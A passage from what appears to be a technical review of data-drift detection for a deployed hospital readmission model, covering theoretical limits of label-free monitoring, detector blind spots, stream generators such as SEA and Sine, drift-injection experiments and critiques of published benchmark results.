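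The lifetime guarantee also ends at the first alarm, when the hospital resets its baseline and starts again. Oda suggests dividing the permitted error among successive periods, for example in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. If the total is 5%, the first period gets 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, so each alarm makes the next harder to trigger. On generated streams, Oda's e-process was slower than repeated ordinary testing, by 20% in one comparison and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6 in another.

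### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

No such method can detect pure concept drift before outcomes arrive. Suppose a model flags every heart-failure patient, and consider two possible worlds with exactly the same mix of patient records:

- In world A, 90% of heart-failure patients are readmitted.
- In world B, 60% are.

Suppose worlds A and B have the same distribution of patient records, P(x), but different relationships between records and outcomes, P(y|x). The model is wrong for 10% of these patients in world A and 40% in world B. A test that uses only the records will raise alarms equally often in both worlds. If its false alarm rate in world A is 5%, its chance of detecting the change in world B is also 5%. More records or a better algorithm can't help it distinguish the two worlds.

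The same argument applies to accuracy estimates. Any label-free method produces the same range of estimates in both worlds, so it can't be reliably right in both. The methods in the earlier section work only to the extent that their assumptions rule out one of the worlds.

*A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) proves that drift exists exactly when the data and the time of observation are statistically dependent. A detector with labels can test whether records and outcomes together depend on time, but one without labels can test only the records, which may not depend on time even when the outcomes do.

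The hospital can address this by obtaining some outcomes or by recording more about the patients. A field showing that a nurse will visit the patient at home would make the heart-failure programme visible in the inputs, but the hospital would still need outcomes to learn how the programme affected readmissions.

### Data that depend on time

*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) argues that a stream with drift can't consist of independent cases. If the distribution can change at an unknown time, recent cases carry information about which distribution the next case will come from. The classical theorems treat the time of the change as fixed, so cases can be independent before and after it.

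Dependence between results within each period is a greater practical problem. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), researchers have extended the bounds on delay to dependent data and found detectors that approach those bounds. But these detectors use the probability of each result given the previous ones, so the hospital would have to model how its errors cluster.

A hospital also has only one history to learn from. A short window of dependent cases contains little information, but a longer one may mix different distributions. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes this dilemma as an uncertainty principle. Guarantees for dependent data usually need an infinitely long record, so the paper describes them as having little practical relevance.

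It also shows that the usual definition of "no change" can fail. For example, a quantity might start at −1 or 1 with equal probability and switch to the other value once, at a random time. Across many possible histories, both values are equally common at every moment, so the distribution never changes, even though each history contains an abrupt jump.

Hinder and colleagues propose that drift has occurred if separate models fitted to separate periods fit the data better than one model fitted to the whole history. Under this definition, a hospital whose readmissions rise every winter has no drift if its model includes a seasonal effect. Whether there is drift therefore depends on which models the hospital allows.

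### Drift that escapes a detector

Some changes can evade a detector even with unlimited data. Suppose a hospital compares the last seven days of records with the seven days before them, moving both windows forward continuously. If a laboratory fault has occurred every Saturday since monitoring began, each window contains one Saturday's worth of faulty records, so the two windows always look the same.

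Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, prove exactly which changes different windows miss:

| Reference window | Changes that remain invisible |
|---|---|
| Moves with the current window and has the same length | Any pattern that repeats once per window length |
| Fixed | Any such pattern whose average matches the reference |
| Grows over time | Only changes within the initial reference period, if the data then stay constant at that period's average |

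The results assume a distance measure that can detect any difference between two distributions, so the blind spots come entirely from the choice of windows. In tests on generated streams, a repeating drift produced no significant result when the current window and the fixed reference window each held 100 cases. The smallest p-value in each stream was between 0.28 and 0.63 in the middle 80% of runs. When the reference window was lengthened to 150 cases, so that it no longer matched the pattern, the p-values were close to zero.

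Combining detectors with windows of different lengths reduces the blind spots. Blind spots can also be used to filter out expected patterns. In data from a water network, one-day windows flagged weekends, whereas one-week windows filtered out the daily and weekly cycles and mainly detected a leak. A hospital could filter out its winter peak in the same way by comparing whole years, but it would then detect other changes much later.

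### When more errors do not call for a new model

A correct alarm about rising errors doesn't guarantee that retraining will reduce them. Suppose a model flags 100 patients with a 90% risk of readmission and leaves another 100 with a 10% risk unflagged. It makes 20 errors on average, which rises to 40 if the risks change to 80% and 20%. But flagging only the first group is still the best decision, so no model with the same inputs could make fewer errors on average. Retraining could still correct the predicted probabilities.

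Conversely, drift can leave a model's error rate unchanged. Suppose a model flags none of 100 patients who each have a 10% risk of returning, so it makes ten errors on average. Later, ten patients on a new drug are certain to return and the other 90 are certain not to. The old model still makes ten errors, so an error-based detector would miss the change, even though a new model that used the drug record could make none.

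In both examples, the lowest achievable error rate has changed. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* that when this rate stays constant, retraining will help if and only if the trained model's error has risen. The proof assumes enough training data and a learning method that approaches the best available model as data accumulate. A hospital can't observe the lowest achievable error rate, so it would have to train a new model and compare it with the old one on recent cases.

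Covariate shift alone can also make a new model necessary, depending on the type of model. Hinder and colleagues show that a linear model may need different weights for two patient populations even if P(y|x) never changes, because the best-fitting line may differ between them. Flexible models such as decision trees can, with enough data, fit both populations at once, so discarding the old data would gain nothing.

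Retraining can increase a model's errors. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, tested models that learn continuously and start again from scratch after each alarm. On generated streams, resetting helped when the drift was severe. On one set of streams with mild drift, models that were reset after their detectors found the change made more errors than models that kept learning without a reset.

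### The case for statistically valid monitoring in healthcare

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* argues that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests with known error rates. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. The paper proposes testing first whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen by more than a stated tolerance, and finally which groups of patients are affected.

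The main advantage is that a regulator can reproduce the test and see how often it would be wrong. The paper argues for formal tests over continuous model updates, which require frequent labels and make it hard to establish which version produced a given prediction. It also argues for them over conformal methods, partly because the exchangeability those methods assume is easily violated. But the paper's tests make an even stronger assumption, that cases within each period are independent and come from a single distribution. The paper states this limitation and lists scarce labels, gradual drift and the search for affected groups as open problems.

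The paper mentions methods for controlling errors across many monitors, but its tests compare two fixed periods and don't account for repeated use. A hospital that ran a data-shift test every month at the 5% level would still have a 46% chance of a false alarm each year.

A valid test can also miss harmful drift. Suppose the hospital tolerates a rise of three percentage points in the error rate and tests each month's 200 discharges against last year's 2,400. The heart-failure programme raises the error rate by six points, but a test at the 5% level would detect that the rise exceeds three points in only about one month in three.

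The paper recommends this kind of test for demonstrating sustained performance. But the test assumes that performance is acceptable, so a month without an alarm may mean only that the hospital had too few patients. To demonstrate that the model still works, the hospital would have to assume the opposite, that errors have risen by at least three points, and collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. Even if the model hadn't changed, the hospital would need about 1,000 patients with known outcomes, or five months of discharges, to have an 80% chance of rejecting it.

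## Experiments on generated data streams

According to Komorniczak, experiments on drift detection almost always use generated streams, in which a program places the drift at a known point.

### How a generator makes a drift

Gomes and Bifet (2017), in *Tutorial 5*, show how to place a drift using MOA, a free program for data-stream experiments. Their first examples use SEA, a generator from 2001, to make 100,000 cases with an abrupt or gradual drift in the middle. The abrupt version works as follows:

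1. Draw three numbers between 0 and 10. Only the first two affect the label.
2. Add the first two. If the sum is 7 or less, the label is 0. Otherwise it is 1.
3. To add noise, flip a chosen share of the labels at random.
4. From case 50,000 onward, use a threshold of 9 instead of 7.

Scikit-multiflow's manual page *skmultiflow.data.SEAGenerator* lists both thresholds among its four for SEA. After the drift, cases with a sum between 7 and 9 get a different label. If all values are equally likely, the share of cases with a sum of s or less is s²/200, so these cases make up 81/200 − 49/200 = 16% of the stream. The distribution of the inputs does not change, so this is pure concept drift. The error rate of a model that had learned the old rule perfectly would rise from 0% to 16%. If noise flips 10% of the labels, it would rise from 10% to 22.8%, slightly more than the doubling in the hospital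 example.

For a gradual drift, the program chooses between the old and new rules at random for each case. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.data.ConceptDriftStream* gives the probability that case t follows the new rule:

f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−4(t − p)/w))

Here p is the centre of the drift and w is its width. With p = 50,000 and w = 20,000, the probability that a case follows the new rule is 12% at case 40,000, 50% at case 50,000 and 88% at case 60,000. The start of a gradual drift is therefore partly a matter of convention. By case 45,000, about 1,570 cases have followed the new rule, but an alarm at that point would count as false if the detection window opened at the centre of the drift.

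Other generators use different rules:

- **Sine** labels a point by whether it lies below a curve. The options in scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.data.SineGenerator* include reversing all the labels, which would make a perfect model wrong about every case.
- **Agrawal** imitates loan applications, with nine inputs and ten possible approval rules. A drift switches from one rule to another. In scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.data.AGRAWALGenerator*, education is independent of salary, unlike among real applicants.
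- **Random tree** builds a decision tree with random splits and gives each end point a random label. A new tree creates a drift. According to CapyMOA, a software library, these streams should in theory favour models that are themselves decision trees.

### Why researchers use generated streams

Calculating recall or detection delay requires knowing when each drift began. In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) point out that even when a real dataset is known to contain drift, the type and timing of the drift are often unknown. They conclude that only artificial data can test whether EDDM suits slow changes and EWMA charts suit abrupt ones. A fall in a model's accuracy can't substitute for a known drift point, because noisy data or a poorly fitted model could also cause the fall.

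A generator also lets researchers vary one thing at a time. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) uses pairs of streams that differ only in the speed of the drift. The rules before and after the drift, the drift point and the balance of labels are the same, so any consistent difference in results must come from speed. Researchers can also repeat a test on hundreds of new streams by changing the random seed. Neither method is possible with a hospital's records, because they cover only one history.

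### The best detector depends on the learner

Most stream experiments use a learner, a model that predicts each case and then learns from its label. The detector monitors the learner's errors, so its results depend on how the learner behaves. Iovine and colleagues demonstrated this with three learners on a Sine stream with gradual drift. The first, naive Bayes, combines simple statistics from all past cases. The second, a Hoeffding tree, is a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. The third, an adaptive Hoeffding tree, also replaces branches that stop working well.

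| Learner | Detector | Cases between false alarms | Drifts missed | Average delay, in cases | Mean time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 70% | 2,689 | 29.6 |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 60% | 2,858 | 14.2 |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 40% | 711 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 40% | 975 | 40.4 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | DDM | 23,130 | 80% | 358 | 14.4 |
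| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 28,891 | 30% | 841 | 22.9 |

DDM had the highest mean time ratio with naive Bayes, and CUSUM had the highest with both trees (higher is better). At 200 patients a month, DDM would raise one false alarm in 99 years with naive Bayes, but one every seven months with a Hoeffding tree. The hospital's model doesn't learn from new cases, so these results can't be used to predict how either detector would perform there.

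For their main comparison, Iovine and colleagues replaced these learners with a simple one that divides the inputs into a grid and predicts the most common recent label in each cell. They tested ten detectors on 16 datasets with nine versions of this learner and averaged the results. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN ranked highest for finding drifts but was among the most prone to false alarms, while DDM and Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. Detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift.

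All ten detectors ran at their default settings, which probably affected the rankings. CUSUM was among the fastest and Page-Hinkley among the slowest, although the two tests are equivalent when set up the same way. The gap therefore reflects default settings and implementation details more than any difference between the tests themselves.

### Real measurements in an artificial order

Some of the 16 datasets came from INSECTS, a collection of real recordings by Souza and colleagues. An optical sensor recorded mosquitoes as they flew past, and a model has to identify their species and sex. Temperature affects how fast mosquitoes beat their wings, so the researchers arranged the recordings by temperature and left temperature out of the model's inputs. A drop from 30°C to 20°C, for example, creates an abrupt drift at a known point.

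The resulting dataset has both real measurements and known drift points. But Souza and colleagues shuffled the recordings within each temperature, which removed any dependence between neighbouring cases, and they accept that some may call the data "semi-real". They also chose the size and spacing of the changes. In one stream with five abrupt changes, the last two are 828 cases apart. Iovine and colleagues credit an alarm to the earlier drift when detection windows overlap, so with windows longer than 828 cases, an alarm caused by the fifth change could count as a detection of the fourth.

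### Whether alarms improve the model

Vaquet and Hinder made 500 streams from each of four generators. Each stream had 1,000 cases and one abrupt drift near the middle. They ran three kinds of learner with real detectors, with no detector, and with a perfect detector that raised an alarm exactly at the drift. The learners started again from scratch after each alarm.

Resets were worthwhile on Sine because the drift was severe. On SEA, where the drift was mild, the perfect detector did about as well as no detector, and detections by real detectors were associated with extra errors.

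Vaquet and Hinder attribute prediction errors mainly to false alarms. They tested 36 combinations of stream generator, learner and drift detector. More false alarms were associated with more prediction errors in 26 combinations and with fewer in two, while the other eight showed no significant relationship. A later first alarm was associated with more errors in 23 combinations and with fewer in three.

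These correlations don't establish that false alarms caused the errors. The detectors monitor errors, so a learner that happens to do badly on a stream will tend to set off more alarms. With 500 streams, even a correlation of 0.15 would pass the study's significance test. Comparing a perfect detector with no detector gives stronger evidence because it includes every stream, whether or not a real detector raised an alarm. This comparison shows that even a perfectly timed reset may gain nothing when drift is mild.

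Komorniczak generated 500 streams of 100,000 cases from each of seven generators and used an artificial detector that raised alarms at random. In the main experiment, higher accuracy went with fewer missed drifts but more false alarms.

The two studies treat models differently, which could explain the conflict. Komorniczak's models learned from a single batch of 200 cases and then stayed fixed until the next alarm. A false alarm therefore did little harm, because it replaced a model with another built from about as much data. In Vaquet and Hinder's tests, a false alarm discarded everything the model had learned. A hospital that had trained its model on years of records would lose far more by starting again after a false alarm, but it would lose only some staff time if someone investigated before changing the model.

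Komorniczak's detector raised alarms at random, so more alarms meant both more drifts caught and more false alarms. Accuracy can therefore rise with the number of false alarms even if the false alarms do nothing to improve it. A real detector might catch more drifts without raising more false alarms, or vice versa.

Even so, the study gives good reason not to judge a detector by the accuracy of the model it resets. Komorniczak cites a 2017 experiment by Albert Bifet in which rebuilding a model at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than any of the drift detectors tested. The INSECTS results support this. On the stream with five abrupt changes, DDM raised exactly five alarms but gave the lowest accuracy of seven detectors, 60.4%. STEPD gave the highest, 66.0%, after raising 28 alarms.

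Komorniczak also reports that accuracy had little relation to detection quality on Sine and Agrawal streams, where the drifts barely affected accuracy. Those streams may have contained no drift. To create drift, the study restarted the generator with a new random seed, but in scikit-multiflow, the software it used, the seed and the labelling rule are separate settings for both generators, so changing only the seed produces new cases under the old rule. Vaquet and Hinder describe their Sine drift as a label flip, which is the most severe drift possible. The two papers' "Sine" results may therefore not be comparable, since Komorniczak's stream may have had no drift.

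### Calibrating detectors on drift-free streams

A detector can look better than another simply because its settings make it more sensitive. To address this, Oda first ran each detector on streams without drift and adjusted its settings until it raised no false alarms. Oda then tested the detectors on streams of 20,000 cases, generated with different random seeds, with a change halfway through.

At their default settings, DDM had raised false alarms on 80% of drift-free streams and EDDM on all of them. Calibration changed the comparison considerably:

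- DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting Oda tried.
- Page-Hinkley could avoid them only with a threshold so high that it missed every SEA drift.
- ADWIN missed 60% of SEA drifts, the same as before calibration.

Oda's own monitor found every drift without a false alarm, after 500 to 1,650 cases. It trains two classifiers to tell old cases from new, one using only the inputs and the other using the outcomes as well. If adding the outcomes makes the periods easier to tell apart, P(y|x) has changed and the monitor reports real drift. If only the inputs differ, it reports virtual drift. If the inputs barely overlap, it reports that the periods are incomparable, because nobody can tell whether P(y|x) has changed.

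Distinguishing covariate shift from real drift saved labels in Oda's tests. Retraining after a covariate shift used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%, while retraining after a SEA drift raised it from 86.7% to 91.7%. The monitor cannot identify real drift without labels, and when Oda delayed them by 1,000 cases, detection came exactly 1,000 cases later.

This success is weaker evidence than the other detectors' failures. There were ten streams of each kind, so finding all ten SEA drifts shows only that the true recall is above about 74%. Each generated stream also contained either a pure concept drift or a pure covariate shift, the two types the monitor was designed to separate.

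Requiring no false alarms is also very strict. Ten streams of 20,000 cases equal 83 years of discharges at the hospital, which could easily tolerate one false alarm every few years. Some of the detectors that failed Oda's test might be useful at that rate. A detector that raises no false alarms during calibration may also still raise them later. If a researcher sets a threshold just above the highest value reached in ten drift-free streams, an eleventh stream has a 1 in 11 chance of crossing it.

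Calibration also applies only to similar data. Souza and colleagues shuffled 905,145 insect recordings, which should remove any drift, although their list of datasets describes this stream as changing throughout. DDM raised three alarms on it, ADWIN raised 237 and STEPD raised 444. DDM often raised false alarms in Oda's tests, but those used different data and different learners. The learner on the insect recordings was wrong more than half the time.

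The hospital should therefore calibrate a detector at its own error rate. Its model is fixed, so an error-based detector needs only a sequence of 0s and 1s:

1. Generate 1,000 runs of 24,000 patients, or ten years of discharges, with errors in 10% of cases.
2. Find the threshold that 5% of the runs cross.
3. Check it on 1,000 new runs.
4. Raise the error rate to 16% partway through further runs and measure the delay.

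With 1,000 runs, the check in step 3 estimates the false alarm probability to within about 1.4 percentage points. If the hospital's errors cluster, the generated errors must cluster in the same way, or the threshold will be too low.

### What generated streams can and cannot establish

Generated streams are useful for exposing detectors' failures. A detector that keeps raising false alarms on simple, stable data is unlikely to do better on a hospital's messier records if the model and error rate are similar. Researchers can also use generated streams to compare detectors under stated conditions and see which conditions change the ranking. Good results are harder to generalize, and Cerqueira and colleagues consider it unclear whether conclusions from simplified streams hold in real settings.

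The researchers set how often drift occurs in their streams, so these experiments can't show how often it occurs in practice. At 200 patients a month, Vaquet and Hinder's streams have one drift in five months and Oda's have one in about eight years. Komorniczak's range from one every 20 months to one every 14 years. Precision figures from these studies would not apply to a hospital where drift was rarer or more common than in the streams.

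Researchers also choose the size of the drift. Vaquet and Hinder used abrupt concept drift because it had increased errors most in earlier work, and smaller increases would have gone undetected. That makes sense for studying what happens after an alarm, but it favours easily detected changes. The heart-failure programme changes the error rate far less than reversing the labels in Sine does.

Real drift may also take forms that the standard generators don't produce. *OEBench* (2023) compared six popular generators with a collection of real data streams. The generated streams had no missing values, fewer anomalies and a much narrower range of drift. Methods that did well on the generated streams did not necessarily do well on the real ones. Most generators also draw each case independently, as *CaDrift* points out, so tests that use them can't measure how many false alarms clustered errors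 would cause.

Newer generators address some of these problems. *CaDrift* makes each case depend partly on the one before and links the inputs through cause and effect. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) extends CaDrift by estimating those links from real datasets. It can represent changes that SEA cannot. For example, sicker patients may be more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of severity changes and the records don't include severity, the relation between treatment and recovery will change even though the treatment works as well as before. A stream built this way resembles hospital data more closely, but the researcher still decides when severity changes and by how much.

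## Experiments that inject drift into real data

Researchers can also take real records and alter them from a chosen point onward. The hospital could run last year's 2,400 discharges through its monitor and multiply every creatinine value by 88 from the 1,201st patient on. The records keep the missing values, rare diagnoses and complex relations between inputs that generated streams usually lack, and the researcher knows when the fault began. The drawbacks are that the researcher decides what changes and by how much, and that the records often lose their original order.

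### Early tests on images

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested detectors on handwritten digits and small photographs. They added noise, rotated and zoomed images, removed images of one class, or made tiny changes calculated to fool the model. Each change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They ran the detectors on samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

The best method applied a KS test to each of the model's class probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction. With 100 images, it detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. Its overall detection rate would therefore be 48% in an evaluation with equal numbers of large and small shifts, and 75% in one with nine large shifts for every small one.

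The method also detected harmless shifts. Photographs of objects from new angles differed clearly from the old ones, but the model classified them just as well. Rabanser and colleagues left open how to test data in which neighbouring cases resemble each other, a question that matters for hospitals.

### A common framework for data streams

Cerqueira and colleagues extended this approach to data streams. Their procedure is as follows:

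1. Shuffle the records to remove any drift already present.
2. Choose a random starting point for the new drift, between 50% and 80% of the way through.
3. Feed the records one at a time to a Hoeffding tree, which predicts each case and then learns from its label.
4. Alter every record after the starting point or, for gradual drift, a growing share of them.
5. Repeat this 50 times for each dataset and kind of change.

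They used seven datasets, on subjects such as electricity prices, forest cover and gas sensors. None contains hospital records. The framework makes four kinds of change:

- **Feature filtering** drops every record in which a randomly chosen input is above its median. The hospital would do this if it stopped treating the older half of its patients.
- **Feature permutation** reorders the inputs, so that a patient's age might arrive in the creatinine column.
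- **Class prior drift** drops some of the cases with a chosen label, such as half of the readmitted patients.
- **Label swap** gives every case in one class the label of another.

Detectors often do well only with settings chosen for the test data, so Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. They list 15 detectors but report results for only 14, leaving out EDDM. The table gives the average F1 score on abrupt drift for five of the 14, followed by each detector's average rank among the 14.

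| Detector | Filtering | Permutation | Class prior | Label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 (4.4) | 0.61 (2.7) | 0.30 (3.9) | 0.37 (1.1) |
| STEPD | 0.26 (3.4) | 0.53 (3.7) | 0.28 (4.3) | 0.33 (2.4) |
| ADWIN | 0.24 (4.1) | 0.27 (7.6) | 0.31 (4.1) | 0.16 (7.1) |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.02 (13.1) | 0.00 (12.9) | 0.06 (11.6) | 0.09 (10.1) |
| ABCD(X) | 0.02 (12.7) | 0.98 (1.0) | 0.00 (13.1) | 0.00 (13.1) |

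The detectors that did well most consistently were SEED, a relative of ADWIN that compares blocks of cases, and STEPD, which compares recent accuracy with earlier accuracy. ABCD(X), which uses only the inputs, came first on every dataset when the inputs were permuted and close to last when the labels were swapped. Swapping labels leaves the inputs unchanged, so no input-only detector could have found it.

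ABCD(X)'s failure on filtering is more surprising, because filtering removes about half the cases and changes the inputs greatly. Cerqueira and colleagues write that input-only detectors do better on changes to the inputs, but for ABCD(X) this holds only for permutation. This is probably because ABCD(X) compresses each record, rebuilds it and monitors how much the copy differs from the original. A record with its columns in the wrong order is hard to rebuild, whereas the records left after filtering are ordinary.

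### When silence counts as a miss

Even the best detectors scored poorly on filtering and class prior drift. SEED found 93% of abrupt permutations but only 29% of abrupt filterings. The framework counts every injected change as a drift to detect, whether or not it harms the model, but most of the detectors monitor errors.

Suppose the hospital's model misses 14 of the 40 patients readmitted each month and wrongly flags 6 of the other 160, for an error rate of 10%. If half of the readmitted patients disappear from the data, the model makes 7 + 6 = 13 errors on 180 patients, or 7.2%. A detector that looks for a rise in errors should not raise an alarm, but the test would count the lack of an alarm as a missed detection.

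The effect of the label swap also depends on the number of classes. In a dataset with ten classes, it might relabel a tenth of the cases. In one with two classes, such as the electricity data, it gives every later case the same label. At the hospital, this would be like losing the feed that reports readmissions, so that every patient appears to have stayed well. A model that keeps learning would soon predict the same outcome for everyone and match the label every time.

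The rankings also depend on the learner. On the electricity data, Page-Hinkley's F1 score for label swaps was 0.02 with a Hoeffding tree but 0.78 with OzaBoost, a method that combines many models. The higher score matched STEPD's, and only SEED's was better. This result weakens the paper's conclusion that Page-Hinkley has fundamental limitations whatever its settings.

A detector can also rank well and still perform poorly. GMA had the best average rank on gradual filtering, but its precision was 7%. Random alarms would have done about as well, as calculated earlier.

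### What shuffling and immediate labels remove

Shuffling the records gives the researcher a starting point without drift, but it also removes seasonal and weekly patterns, slow trends and runs of similar cases, as Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge. Each shuffled record is unrelated to the one before, which is the same weakness that *CaDrift* identifies in most generated streams.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set alarm thresholds on shuffled records and then ran the detectors on records in their original order. On two real streams, 68% to 99% of runs with no injected change produced an alarm. Much of this came from natural drift in the records, and part came from dependence between cases. Setting the thresholds on records in their original order eliminated the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all of the injected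 corruption.

Two of the datasets that Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled, Electricity and Covertype, have strong dependence of this kind. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) found that on such data, detectors that raised more alarms usually led to more accurate models. Neighbouring cases often share a label, so a model that restarts frequently can do well by repeating the latest label. Shuffling removes this misleading advantage, but it also removes the conditions that a monitor faces in deployment.

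In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) kept 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, in their original order. The table had no outcomes, so they constructed a label from how similar products looked. From 60% of the way through, they based some labels on how similar the products' text was instead. They divided the stream into 50 blocks and compared each with a fixed reference, using both inputs and labels.

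Three of the five tests raised alarms on almost every block, with or without injected drift. KS probably did so because two columns of identification numbers differed between the reference and every later block. The gap in those columns was about 0.20, while the injected drift produced a gap of only 0.06 in the label.

A fast approximation of MMD did best, raising alarms on 80% of the blocks with strong drift and 3% of those without. That 3% includes an alarm on a natural change. Every test spiked on one block about halfway through the stream, shortly before the injected drift began, and Pullu and colleagues attribute the spike to daytime traffic. They set the threshold using some of the drift-free blocks that they later used to measure false alarms.

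The same test detected nothing when the drift was weak. Once fully in force, the strong drift changed about 26% of labels and the weak drift about 1.4%. The experiment gives no information about drift between these sizes, so a buyer can't use it to judge whether the test would detect a change in 5% of labels.

Tracking the share of positive labels, a much simpler check, might have caught the weak drift. The drift would have raised that share from about 22.0% to 22.6%, and a reference of 100,000 rows estimates the share to within about 0.3 points. This assumes the share was otherwise steady, which is uncertain in data with natural changes.

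Immediate labels also make detection easier. Cerqueira and colleagues allowed a detection delay of 500 cases on their smallest dataset. With a 30-day wait for labels at the hospital, about 200 of those cases would pass before an error-based detector received its first label for a post-drift case.

The model in the tests also learns from each label as soon as it arrives, so its errors may fade before a slow detector has enough evidence to flag drift. The hospital's fixed model would keep making the same errors until someone intervened. The tests may therefore understate both how well slow detectors would work at the hospital and how long every detector would take to detect drift there.

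### Making everyone older

Singh also varied the batch size in the census test described earlier. Over 30 days without drift, PSI raised an alarm every day with batches of 50 and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200. With batches of 100, it raised an alarm on 29 days, although the chi-square formula for ten equal bins gives about seven. The extra alarms probably come from almost empty bins in the real data. Most people in the dataset report no capital gains and come from the same country, which leaves few records for some bins, and an empty bin can push PSI over its threshold.

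The counts for the other tests are harder to trust. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the tables show identical results with and without it for three tests at ten batch sizes. The text also gives the corrected significance threshold as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036.

As noted earlier, KS raised far fewer alarms than 14 uncorrected tests should, and MMD also raised fewer than expected. MMD runs one test a day, so at the 5% level it should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, but the tables give an average of 0.2. Both tests may have used stricter thresholds than the text describes.

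Singh then injected drift by raising people's ages over ten days, leaving the other 13 inputs unchanged. The table shows the share of drift days with an alarm.

| Test | Ages rise by 5 years | Ages rise by 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 30% | 90% |
| Classifier that separates old from new | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0% | 0% |

Tests that check each input separately are well suited to detecting a change in one input. MMD compares whole records, so the change is harder to detect because the 13 unchanged inputs dilute the difference. One census column also contains values in the hundreds of thousands, which would have dominated age in the distance calculation unless Singh rescaled them.

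The size of the shift matters as well. At the Australian hospital that Williams and colleagues studied, the average age of patients rose by 1.7 years over six years. A detection rate for a 20-year rise in ten days may be relevant to a fault in the date-of-birth field, but it gives little idea of how well the tests would detect an ageing population.

### Weakening one relation

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* fits equations to a survey of mental health among technology workers, modelling each answer as dependent on the answers presumed to cause it. The paper uses these equations, which it calls a "digital twin", to generate new respondents in place of the real records. A researcher can then change one relation between answers and leave the others intact.

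The model in their test predicts whether a respondent has sought treatment, and it relies heavily on whether mental health problems interfere with the person's work. Over 20 steps, the researchers weakened the link between work interference and treatment by half, as if people with the same problems were increasingly trying to cope alone. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

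No label-free monitor gave a reliable warning. A check on how well the records could be rebuilt after compression never raised an alarm. Jensen-Shannon divergence exceeded its threshold at five of the first 10 points tested and nine of the last 11. Chance could easily explain that difference, so its alarms were of little use for judging the size of the drift.

This failure was guaranteed because the simulation changed only P(y|x). The experiment illustrates the theoretical limit with realistic data, but it can't show how often real concept drift leaves the input distribution unchanged.

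The result for delayed labels also follows from the design. With immediate labels, a monitor set to detect a fall of more than five percentage points in precision first raised an alarm at step 6. Each step represents about 1.7 days, so the researchers treated a month's delay as 18 steps, which moves the alarm to step 24. The simulation ended at step 20, before the delayed alarm could occur. Another week would have produced an alarm, but the model would have scored about 9,000 people during the delay.

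The researchers chose this link because they expected the model to depend on it. When they weakened the links from four other important answers by up to half, precision never stayed below 0.70 for three steps in a row. A monitoring test based on any of those four would have involved much less harm.

### Changing the scores or the monitored figure

Some experiments alter the model's predictions rather than the records. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, used a model that predicts from MRI scans whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a tumour. They divided its predictions among four simulated sites by where the scans came from. To create drift, they replaced stretches of predicted probabilities with random values, then used KS tests to look for the change.

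A single monitor for all four sites had an F1 score of 0.671. Separate monitors, each with a reference from its own site, averaged 0.774. They caught 86% of the batches with drift, compared with 55% for the single monitor, but they raised alarms on 14% of drift-free batches, compared with 7%. If false alarms at the four sites were independent, at least one site would have a false alarm in about 44% of rounds.

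The higher F1 score partly reflects the amount of injected drift, which lasted for 20% to 50% of each series. If only 2% of batches contained drift, precision would be about 11% for the separate monitors and 13% for the single one. One site had only 11 reference cases. Even with 100 new patients, a KS test there would raise an alarm at the 5% level only if the two cumulative distributions differed by at least about 0.43 at some point.

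Random scores imitate a software fault reasonably well. A new scanner or a different mix of patients would change the scores more systematically, and could make them less accurate while leaving them looking normal. Rafael-Palou and colleagues did not measure whether the drift they injected made the predictions worse.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) altered the monitored metric itself, the demographic parity difference. This is the gap between groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction. Narla adjusted models to reduce the gap, then simulated a regression by moving it 60% of the way back to its original value. A CUSUM added up any excess above 0.11 and raised an alarm when the total passed 0.1.

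Of 21 combinations of model and dataset, nine set off the alarm almost at once because the adjustment had never brought the gap below 0.1. Five set it off seven or eight steps into the simulated regression, and the other seven never did.

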